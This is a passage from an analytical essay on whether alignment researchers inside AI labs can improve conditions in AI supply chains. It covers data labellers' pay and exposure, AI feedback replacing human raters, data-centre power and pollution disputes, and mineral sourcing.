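The best-documented dispute of 2026 was again in Nairobi, where Sama's workers were labelling videos recorded by Meta's smart glasses. In February, two Swedish newspapers working with a Kenyan journalist revealed that the workers had to watch intimate scenes, including people using the bathroom. On 16 April, after Meta gave notice that it was ending its contract, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that Sama had asked Meta to reconsider, without success.

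Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed one of the workers under the name Grace. She had been with Sama for more than ten years and earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax. If she worked 22 eight-hour nights a month, she earned about $1.31 an hour, which in dollars is almost the same as the lowest take-home pay on OpenAI's contract four years earlier. Sama disputed the general picture and said its workers received living wages and full benefits.

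Meta controlled more of the work than an ordinary customer does. Grace said the labellers used Meta's software, and Meta's system tracked everything from their productivity to their bathroom breaks. She also said Meta emptied their work queues at about midnight on the day the Swedish story came out, and managers then tried to find out who had leaked.

Grace and her colleagues heard that Meta ended its contract with Sama because of the exposé. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek article based on the Guardian's reporting. Both explanations could be true. If Meta did find the conditions unacceptable, it could have paid Sama to improve them. It could also have funded severance pay. Three months' pay for all 1,108 workers would have cost about $765,000 if everyone had earned what Grace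 did.

A buyer that leaves a bad supplier can improve its own record while the supplier's workers lose their income. An insider who asks her employer to drop a supplier risks the same outcome. She might do better to ask first for higher wages and a deadline for improvements, with help for the workers if the contract has to end.

In November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was winding down altogether. Sama's letter to creditors gave litigation as the main reason, but the loss of the Meta contract seems likely to have contributed.

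### Replacing raters with AI feedback

Alignment researchers can also expose fewer people to disturbing text by giving some of the work to a model. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers gave a model written principles. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers, and then a model compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one. The researchers used those choices in place of human judgements about harmfulness, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

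AI feedback relieved people of judging the harmful answers, but people still did part of the work. The researchers used about 183,000 AI comparisons to teach harmlessness and about 135,000 human comparisons to teach helpfulness. Human red-teamers had also written more than 42,000 of the prompts that tested the model's harmlessness.

If a person would have needed a minute for each of the 183,000 comparisons, the model saved about 3,000 hours of work, for which raters at $15 an hour would have earned about $46,000. If each comparison used as much electricity as Google's median prompt, the total was about 44 kWh, so energy is a minor consideration.

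Whether replacing labellers with a model benefits them depends on what they would have been reading. They all lose a wage, but someone who spends nine hours a day reading descriptions of child abuse is also spared serious harm, while someone who compares recipes is spared almost none. Some of Sama's former OpenAI labellers had no equally well-paid work to go to, so losing even the worst of these jobs can be hard. That is a reason to help them find other work, but a poor reason to keep giving people traumatic material that a model could judge equally well.

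AI feedback may also weaken raters' bargaining power before any of them lose work, because a company that can automate a task has less to fear from a strike. Documents seen by Wired indicated that GlobalLogic was using raters' judgements to automate rating. The raters had been paid once for each judgement, although an automated system could use it indefinitely.

A researcher who switches to AI feedback can avoid contributing to the harms of exposure while admitting that the switch hasn't helped the raters. She could use some of the money saved to raise pay for the tasks that still need people, or ask her employer to give notice and severance to the raters who lose their work.

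### Requests that left no record

The cases that reach the press are a poor sample for judging how often insiders succeed. Suppose 100 researchers privately ask for better pay for their raters, and 30 succeed. Reporters might hear of none of these attempts, or of only one. Insiders would look very effective if that one case came from a company pleased with its new policy, and useless if it came from a leaked contract.

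Researchers' attempts to improve pay can go unrecorded whether they succeed or fail. A researcher who budgets an extra $2 an hour for the raters in her study has no reason to announce it, and the raters may never know that the rate could have been lower. The lack of reports that researchers at OpenAI objected is therefore weak evidence that none did. A better test would be to ask researchers at several labs what they had requested and what happened, then compare their answers with suppliers' pay records from before and after the requests. Labs could make this easier by publishing workers' pay rates as well as the fees paid to suppliers.

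### How insiders compare with journalists, courts and unions

People inside a lab can change pay and conditions before anyone starts work. A rule like DeepMind's applies to the next study automatically, so workers benefit without having to organise, complain or risk dismissal. But it lasts only as long as the lab wants it, and workers outside the company can't easily find out whether researchers follow it.

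Journalists can reveal contract terms that insiders can't publish. Columbia Journalism Review credits an earlier Time investigation of Facebook's moderators at Sama with leading to a lawsuit and a successful vote to unionise. The smart-glasses story prompted Kenya's data protection authority to open an investigation on its own initiative, according to HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026). Yet if the workers are right about why Meta ended the contract, the same story also led to more than a thousand people losing their jobs. Publicity pushes a company to end the scandal, which it can do without raising pay.

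Courts can make a company pay even if it ignores bad publicity, but they are slow. News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless* describes a suit by 185 former moderators seeking $1.6 billion from Meta and Sama. Kenya's Court of Appeal has ruled that they can sue Meta locally. That ruling became more important when Sama went into liquidation, because Sama may have little money left to pay damages.

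American data workers have gone to court as well. Plaintiffs accuse the labelling company Surge AI of wrongly treating employees as independent contractors, failing to pay for training and setting nearly impossible time limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) also covers suits against Scale AI over low pay and distressing images. In Europe, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 about tracking on Outlier, Scale's platform for freelancers, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. These are allegations, but a win could change terms for far more people than any single research team hires, since Outlier alone has more than 900,000 freelancers.

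Unions have the clearest record on wages. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) had no formal right to bargain, but its campaign raised hourly pay by up to half, from $10 to $15, for probably several thousand raters. Google had already published a $15 standard, but the raters did not get that pay until they organised. The union could cite the standard in its campaign, and its members included Alphabet employees as well as contractors.

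Associations run by data workers are newer. The German article *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* describes the launch of Data Workers United, an international network that brought together more than a hundred people online in late November 2026. The network plans to train workers, help them organise disputes and hold a congress in 2027. A philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam funds it. So at least one funder outside AI safety has taken on part of the problem, as premise 4 requires.

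Many of the network's potential members can't talk about their work because their contracts forbid it. An alignment researcher inside a lab could help, without leaving the field, by asking the lab to stop imposing those secrecy clauses on the people who rate its models.

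## Case histories of data centres and minerals: who changed purchasing

An alignment team may choose the platform and pay for its own raters, but it doesn't sign power contracts or choose smelters, so an insider who wants cleaner electricity or better-sourced metal has to change what the whole company buys. Some Amazon employees have been publicly trying to do that since 2018. According to Muldoon and colleagues, Amazon is one of three companies that together hold two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity for training advanced AI. It also supplies computing to Anthropic, so its employees count as insiders.

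### Amazon's climate pledge

The campaign began when several employees, including the designer Emily Cunningham, filed identical shareholder resolutions asking Amazon for a comprehensive climate plan. A shareholder resolution is a proposal that shareholders can vote on. The employees formed a group called Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and wrote an open letter to win support.

| Date | Event |
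|---|---|
| 2017 | Amazon makes a long-term commitment to 100% renewable energy |
| Late 2018 | Employees file the resolutions |
| February 2019 | Amazon promises to publish its carbon footprint and make half its shipments carbon neutral by 2030 |
| April 2019 | Employees publish the open letter, which more than 8,100 of them eventually sign |
| May 2019 | The resolution fails, with 31% of the shares voted in favour |
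| 9 September 2019 | Employees announce a walkout |
| 19 September 2019 | Amazon announces its Climate Pledge |
| 20 September 2019 | Employees walk out |

Amazon (2019) promised net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, with 80% renewable energy by 2024 and 100% by 2030. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, presented the pledge. Amazon also ordered 100,000 electric delivery vans from Rivian. On the same day, it disclosed its carbon footprint for the first time, reporting 44.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2018.

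The employees didn't get everything they wanted. The Los Angeles Times article *Jeff Bezos expanded Amazon's climate change pledge. His workers want more* (2019) reports that Bezos would keep selling computing services to oil and gas companies and promised only to take a "hard look" at donations to politicians who deny climate change. The group had also asked for net-zero emissions by 2030, ten years before Amazon's target.

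### Whether the employees caused the pledge

The timing suggests that the employees had some effect. Bezos held his press conference ten days after they announced the walkout, and Scientific American describes it as an apparent attempt to come to terms with them. Trellis' *How employee activists inspired Amazon's Climate Pledge* credits their activism with a major role. The employees' own group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, claims on its website to have "won the Climate Pledge".

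According to Hillsdon, who wrote about employee activism for Reuters Events, managers said the plan had been in place for a while and denied that the group had influenced it. Both sides had a motive for their account, because organisers attract members by claiming victories, and managers who admit that a walkout worked may face another one.

Amazon can hardly have arranged an order for 100,000 vans in ten days, and it had already invested $440 million in Rivian. The walkout therefore explains the date of the announcement better than it explains the plan. But employees had been campaigning since late 2018. Managers could have begun work on the plan in the spring of 2019, after the resolutions, and still truthfully said in September that it had been in place for a while. Gizmodo Australia attributes even the February promise on shipments to the resolutions.

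The renewable energy deadline is the closest match between what staff asked for and what they got. The staff group wanted 100% renewable energy by 2030, and Amazon attached that date to what had been a long-term commitment. However, Kneese (2023) points out in *Climate Justice & Labor Rights* that 2030 is a popular year for corporate climate targets because of the United Nations' development goals. Amazon might therefore have chosen it without prompting from staff.

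Others were pressing Amazon too. Greenpeace had accused it in February of breaking its renewable-energy commitment in Virginia. In August Bezos had signed a statement by nearly 200 companies promising to consider workers and communities as well as shareholders, and a United Nations climate summit was about to open in New York. Some large companies had acted years earlier. *Jeff Bezos' "Climate Pledge" is, at last, a milestone step forward* (Sturcken, 2019), a statement for the Environmental Defense Fund, welcomed Amazon to a group that already included Walmart and McDonald's.

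The employees probably brought the announcement forward, and quite possibly made the targets stricter. The evidence that Amazon would have made no pledge without them is much weaker. Planning documents dated before the first resolution would settle much of this, but any such documents would be with Amazon's managers.

Most participants in the campaign only had to sign a letter, which takes minutes. About 1% of the workforce signed, and an alignment researcher could have done so without giving up any significant research. Hillsdon also describes a less confrontational route. The founder of Planetgroups, a German non-profit that supports green groups inside companies, says that sustainability teams are often short of resources and that volunteers can make suggestions on their behalf. A researcher who joins such a group supports the specialists, who still handle the power contracts.

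### The dismissals and the letter on AI

Amazon fired Cunningham and another designer, Maren Costa, in April 2020. They had organised colleagues around climate change and, during the pandemic, around conditions in Amazon's warehouses. The company said they had been "repeatedly violating internal policies" (Meyersohn, *Amazon settles case with former employees who claim they were illegally fired*, 2021). A year later the National Labor Relations Board found the dismissals illegal (Axios, *Amazon settles with fired tech workers who criticized company*, 2021). Amazon settled in September 2021. The two women said the company would have to pay their lost wages and post a notice to its technology and warehouse workers nationwide (Carrier Management, 2021).

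Amazon had disciplined and threatened both women after the climate strike, but fired them only after their group organised in support of low-paid workers. Kneese infers that companies may indulge climate campaigns, which can appeal to customers, while treating solidarity with low-paid workers as a threat to profits. If she is right, an insider risks more by campaigning for data workers than for wind farms. Two dismissals are weak evidence for that, since the pandemic had made warehouse conditions an unusually sensitive subject.

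Amazon Employees for Climate Justice turned its attention to AI in November 2025 with a new open letter. More than 1,000 employees, from supermarket cashiers to IT support technicians, signed it anonymously, according to Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*. They accused Amazon of casting aside its climate goals to build AI and demanded that it run every data centre on "100% additional, local renewable energy, 24/7".

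This demand is much stricter than the 2019 target. A company can meet an ordinary renewable target by buying as much clean electricity over a year as it uses, even if gas power stations supply some of its data centres at night. Greenpeace complained in 2019 that renewables supplied only 12% of the power for Amazon's data centres in Virginia, although the company was building wind and solar farms elsewhere. Amazon later reported that it had reached its 100% target in 2023, seven years early. Its total emissions still rose 6% in 2024, partly because it was building data centres so quickly.

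Amazon called the claim that it had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false", and pointed to two nuclear power agreements and more than 600 renewable projects. It doesn't appear to have accepted the group's demand. Fewer employees signed than in 2019, though the workforce had grown to 1.53 million. Amazon had also announced 14,000 job cuts a month before the letter, and employees who fear losing their jobs can't easily threaten to leave.

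Shareholders have not helped much either. In 2025 Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal for more reporting on how data centres affect the company's climate commitments, according to a copy of its filing on FinancialReports (2025). Another proposal that year, on an alternative way of reporting emissions, got about 14% of the votes cast for or against.

Three of the employees then spoke at a Seattle council hearing in June 2026 (Rogelberg 2026, *Big Tech is desperate*). One of the three, Patrick Schloesser, a software engineer at Amazon's cloud business, wanted technology companies to match the energy they consume with renewables. The council approved a one-year moratorium on new data centres in the city. But residents had already objected to proposals for five large sites, so the council might well have approved it without the employees. Amazon said it had no plans to build in Seattle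 anyway.

### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, burns gas to generate electricity for its data centres around Memphis. Turbines are a quick way to get power when the local grid can't supply enough, but they emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog and can aggravate asthma.

At the first Memphis site, xAI operated 26 turbines without the required permits, according to the civil rights organisation NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center. Environmental Health News' *Elon Musk's xAI faces lawsuit over unpermitted gas turbines* says the turbines had reportedly emitted more than 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which would make xAI one of the largest industrial sources in the county. Residents protested, and the two organisations announced they would sue. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

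That summer xAI brought 27 more turbines to Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi, to power a second data centre called Colossus 2. Rozier reports in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven* that state officials told the company by letter that it needed no air permit because the units were "temporary" and "mobile". The federal Environmental Protection Agency later ruled that such turbines do need permits before they can run. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, has published thermal footage of turbines operating at the site nearly two weeks after that ruling.

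In April 2026 the NAACP, represented by Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech (NAACP, 2026). It alleges violations of the Clean Air Act and seeks up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). At that maximum, a year of violations would cost xAI about $45 million. A company spending billions on a data centre might accept such a fine to open early, so an order to stop the turbines would put more pressure on it.

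In May, the NAACP asked a judge to order xAI to shut the plant down. It alleged that xAI had added another six turbines by mid-April, and that members living nearby were losing sleep and spending less time in their gardens, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* reports. The Trump administration intervened to have the suit dismissed, but the court refused, according to *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution* by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs. That refusal doesn't mean the judge will agree with the plaintiffs about the turbines, and no shutdown order is on record.

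Mississippi moved to let xAI run 41 turbines at Southaven with a permit. People of Color in Tech's *NAACP Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Pollution From Data Centers* (2026) describes an appeal by the NAACP and two other groups against that decision. If the appeal fails, xAI could have a larger plant than the one it is being sued over, though it would have to meet the permit's conditions.

xAI's managers decided to install the turbines, and since then regulators and judges have decided whether the company may run them. No account of the dispute records any part played by xAI's own researchers, either for or against. Some may have objected in private. But a researcher who trains xAI's models would have had no formal role in a permit application, and might have learned about the turbines from the news.

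The case gives some support to premise 4, that others deal with production harms. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, and experienced environmental lawyers have used it. An alignment researcher could have added very little to their legal work. But the lawyers sued only after the turbines had arrived and Southaven's residents had lived near them for months. Someone inside xAI who knew about the plan could have raised the issue of permits before the company installed anything. That person would more likely have been an energy engineer than an alignment researcher.

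### Who pays for new power lines

Data centres can also raise their neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines and transformers for one data centre and recovers the money from all its customers in proportion to the electricity they use. If the data centre uses 30% of the electricity, everyone else pays $140 million for equipment they didn't need. Even if the data centre pays the full $200 million, its demand may push up the price of power across the region.

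Several companies promised in 2026 to cover such costs. Microsoft announced in January that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. A week later, OpenAI said it would pay its own way on energy at its Stargate sites. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, and to work with utilities to estimate and cover the effect of its demand on prices until new generation was available. Anthropic's promise was the broadest of the three in that it explicitly covered both the equipment and the regional price of power.

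These promises followed public and political pressure. A few months earlier, Microsoft had dropped a planned site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. The day before Microsoft's announcement, President Trump said he didn't want Americans to pay higher bills because of data centres and that his team had been working with the company. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to supply or pay for the power their data centres need.

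There is no public record of a staff campaign behind any of these commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many alignment researchers, and some may have argued for the commitments internally, but local opposition and the White House are enough to explain why the companies made them. The companies also had a commercial reason to agree, since a town that expects higher bills is more likely to refuse a data centre.

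The promises cover electricity costs but not pollution. A company can protect its neighbours' bills by building its own gas plant, which is roughly what xAI did in Southaven. The NAACP sued xAI over the pollution six weeks after the company signed the White House pledge. Household savings also depend on how each utility calculates the cost of serving a data centre, and state regulators usually have to approve the resulting rates.

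Opposition continued after the promises. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their local area, and reports that legislators in 14 states were considering bans. But local governments don't always win. Saline Township in Michigan rejected a $16 billion data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, but after the developer sued, the township settled and let construction go ahead.

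Higher levels of government have more power over electricity. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered a pause on grid approvals for data centres. A company that needs such an approval can't replace it with a promise to its neighbours. Premise 3, that alignment researchers have no special leverage, looks stronger here than for data work, because officials can withhold an approval that every large data centre on the grid needs.

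### From the mine to the lab

A lab is much further from a mine than from a power station. A fairly typical route for the tantalum in an AI chip's circuitry has eight steps:

1. A mine sells ore to a trader.
2. The trader sells it to a smelter.
3. The smelter sells refined metal to a company that makes materials or components.
4. That company supplies a chip manufacturer such as TSMC.
5. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia.
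6. Nvidia sells them to a company that builds servers.
7. A cloud company such as Microsoft buys the servers.
8. The lab rents computing from the cloud company.

Some routes are shorter, such as when a lab owns its servers, and others involve several traders. If buyers could trace 90% of the metal at each of the eight steps, and failures were independent, a lab could trace only 43% of it back to a mine.

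Minerals are hard to trace largely because smelters melt together ore from many traders, each of whom may buy from dozens of small mines. Nobody can tell from the resulting metal which mine it came from, so buyers depend on paperwork completed before the ore reached the smelter. That paperwork can be false if someone smuggled the ore across a border or attached a label from an approved mine.

Smelters are also the easiest place to check, because there are far fewer of them than mines. Muldoon and colleagues describe the 259 sources in Nvidia's 2023 report as mining companies, but reports of this kind normally list smelters and refiners. If Nvidia's does too, a reader can use it to trace minerals to within two steps of a mine, but not to a particular mine.

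A lab has less influence over mining than its hardware spending suggests. Muldoon and colleagues cite an estimate that the chips used to train AI in data centres are less than 1% of all high-end chips. Phones, cars and other electronics use the same metals. Tubaro reports a study that found running one generative AI service for a year required as much in minerals and metals as making 5,659 smartphones. Web servers and users' own devices accounted for almost all of that, and a lab doesn't control either through its chip orders.

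The International Energy Agency estimated in 2021 that an onshore wind plant needs nine times as many minerals as a gas plant of the same capacity. Replacing xAI's gas turbines with wind power would give people in Southaven cleaner air but increase demand for mining elsewhere. Anyone who campaigns on both harms therefore has to consider them together, though the extra mining isn't a good reason to keep burning gas.

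Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle to better sourcing. In an invented example, if metal from audited smelters added $1 to the cost of a $30,000 chip, a lab that bought 100,000 chips would pay an extra $100,000 on a $3 billion order. Getting Nvidia to pass a request for audited metal on to its suppliers is harder, because Nvidia has more customers than it can easily supply. Several large cloud companies asking together would have a better chance than one lab.

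### Intel and the conflict minerals law

Intel is the best-documented case of a chip company changing how it buys metal. In the years before 2010, campaigners such as the Enough Project publicised how armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo made money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Intel began tracing these metals in 2009 and sent employees to visit smelters. It also worked with other electronics companies on a programme in which independent auditors checked where smelters got their ore.

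In January 2014 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, announced that the company's new microprocessors would be "conflict-free" for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. The term meant that buying these metals didn't finance armed groups. It didn't cover miners' wages, their safety or damage to rivers.

Krzanich had the authority to make this a company goal and had earlier run Intel's supply chain. Carolyn Duran, who managed the work, had a doctorate in materials science, so a technical researcher did take part, but as a supply-chain manager with a team and a mandate from the company's leadership. Intel also makes many of its own chips, so it was only about four supply-chain steps from a mine, while Nvidia relies on other companies for all its manufacturing.

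The United States Congress passed a law on the same subject in 2010. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires US-listed companies to find out whether the four metals in their products came from Congo or a neighbouring country. If the metals may have come from there, the company has to investigate further and publish a report. The law works by exposing companies to criticism from investors and customers, since it doesn't ban the metals.

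Intel started before the law existed, so the law can't have caused its reform. The law probably made the reform easier, because a smelter has more reason to accept an audit when hundreds of customers need the same information. Even so, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about two-thirds of the companies that filed the first reports, in 2014, couldn't determine whether their metals came from the region.

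The effects in Congo are disputed. Some buyers avoided the region altogether, which was simpler than checking each source, and many miners lost their income. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, compared villages near the affected mines with other villages and estimated that the policy had increased infant deaths near those mines by at least 143%, probably because families had less money for food and health care. Other researchers found more looting and fighting around gold mines, which armed groups could still exploit because gold is easy to smuggle.

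Supporters of the law replied that armed groups had left many of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. They also pointed out that Congo's president had suspended mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, soon after Congress passed the law. The suspension makes it hard to tell how much of the early damage the law caused, but it can't easily explain effects that lasted for years. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the disclosure rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo.

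Intel said it wanted to keep buying from the region through audited sources, which is a better model than leaving. An alignment researcher who persuaded her employer to avoid Congolese metal might do harm despite good intentions. Someone who knew the history of section 1502 would be less likely to make that mistake, so the case supports leaving minerals policy to specialists.

### Distance and job role

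Influence over purchasing probably falls with distance along the supply chain, and probably depends on a person's job. These cases are better evidence for the effect of job than for the effect of distance.

| Case | Who decided | Recorded part played by staff | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's pledge | Bezos and other executives | Thousands signed a letter and many walked out | New climate targets and a published carbon footprint |
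| xAI's turbines | xAI's managers, then regulators and courts | None | Permits at one site and an unresolved lawsuit at the other |
| Electricity costs | Company executives, under political pressure | None | Promises to pay for grid upgrades and power |
| Intel's processors | Intel's executives | Supply-chain staff visited smelters and ran the programme | Sourcing from audited smelters |

Intel's staff had more effect than xAI's, even though the smelters belonged to other companies on other continents and the turbines supplied xAI's own data centre. Distance alone therefore does not determine influence. Intel had an executive who wanted the reform and smelters that its staff could inspect. Distance may still explain why no company that only rents its chips has made a similar reform, but the companies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

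Job role fits the record more closely. Executives made the purchasing decisions, and at Intel, supply-chain staff carried them out. Amazon's designers and engineers had no authority over power contracts, and any effect they had came from acting in large numbers. No alignment researcher is credited in these histories with changing what a company bought.

All of these cases became known through a public event, such as a walkout, a lawsuit or a chief executive's announcement. As with raters' pay, quiet requests leave no record, so the cases can't show how often staff succeed. Alignment researchers may be absent from these cases partly because there were so few of them when Intel and Amazon changed their policies.

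An insider would probably need a job like Duran's to have as much influence over metals as she had. An alignment researcher would have to give up alignment research to take such a job, but she could sign a colleague's letter about power contracts in a few minutes.
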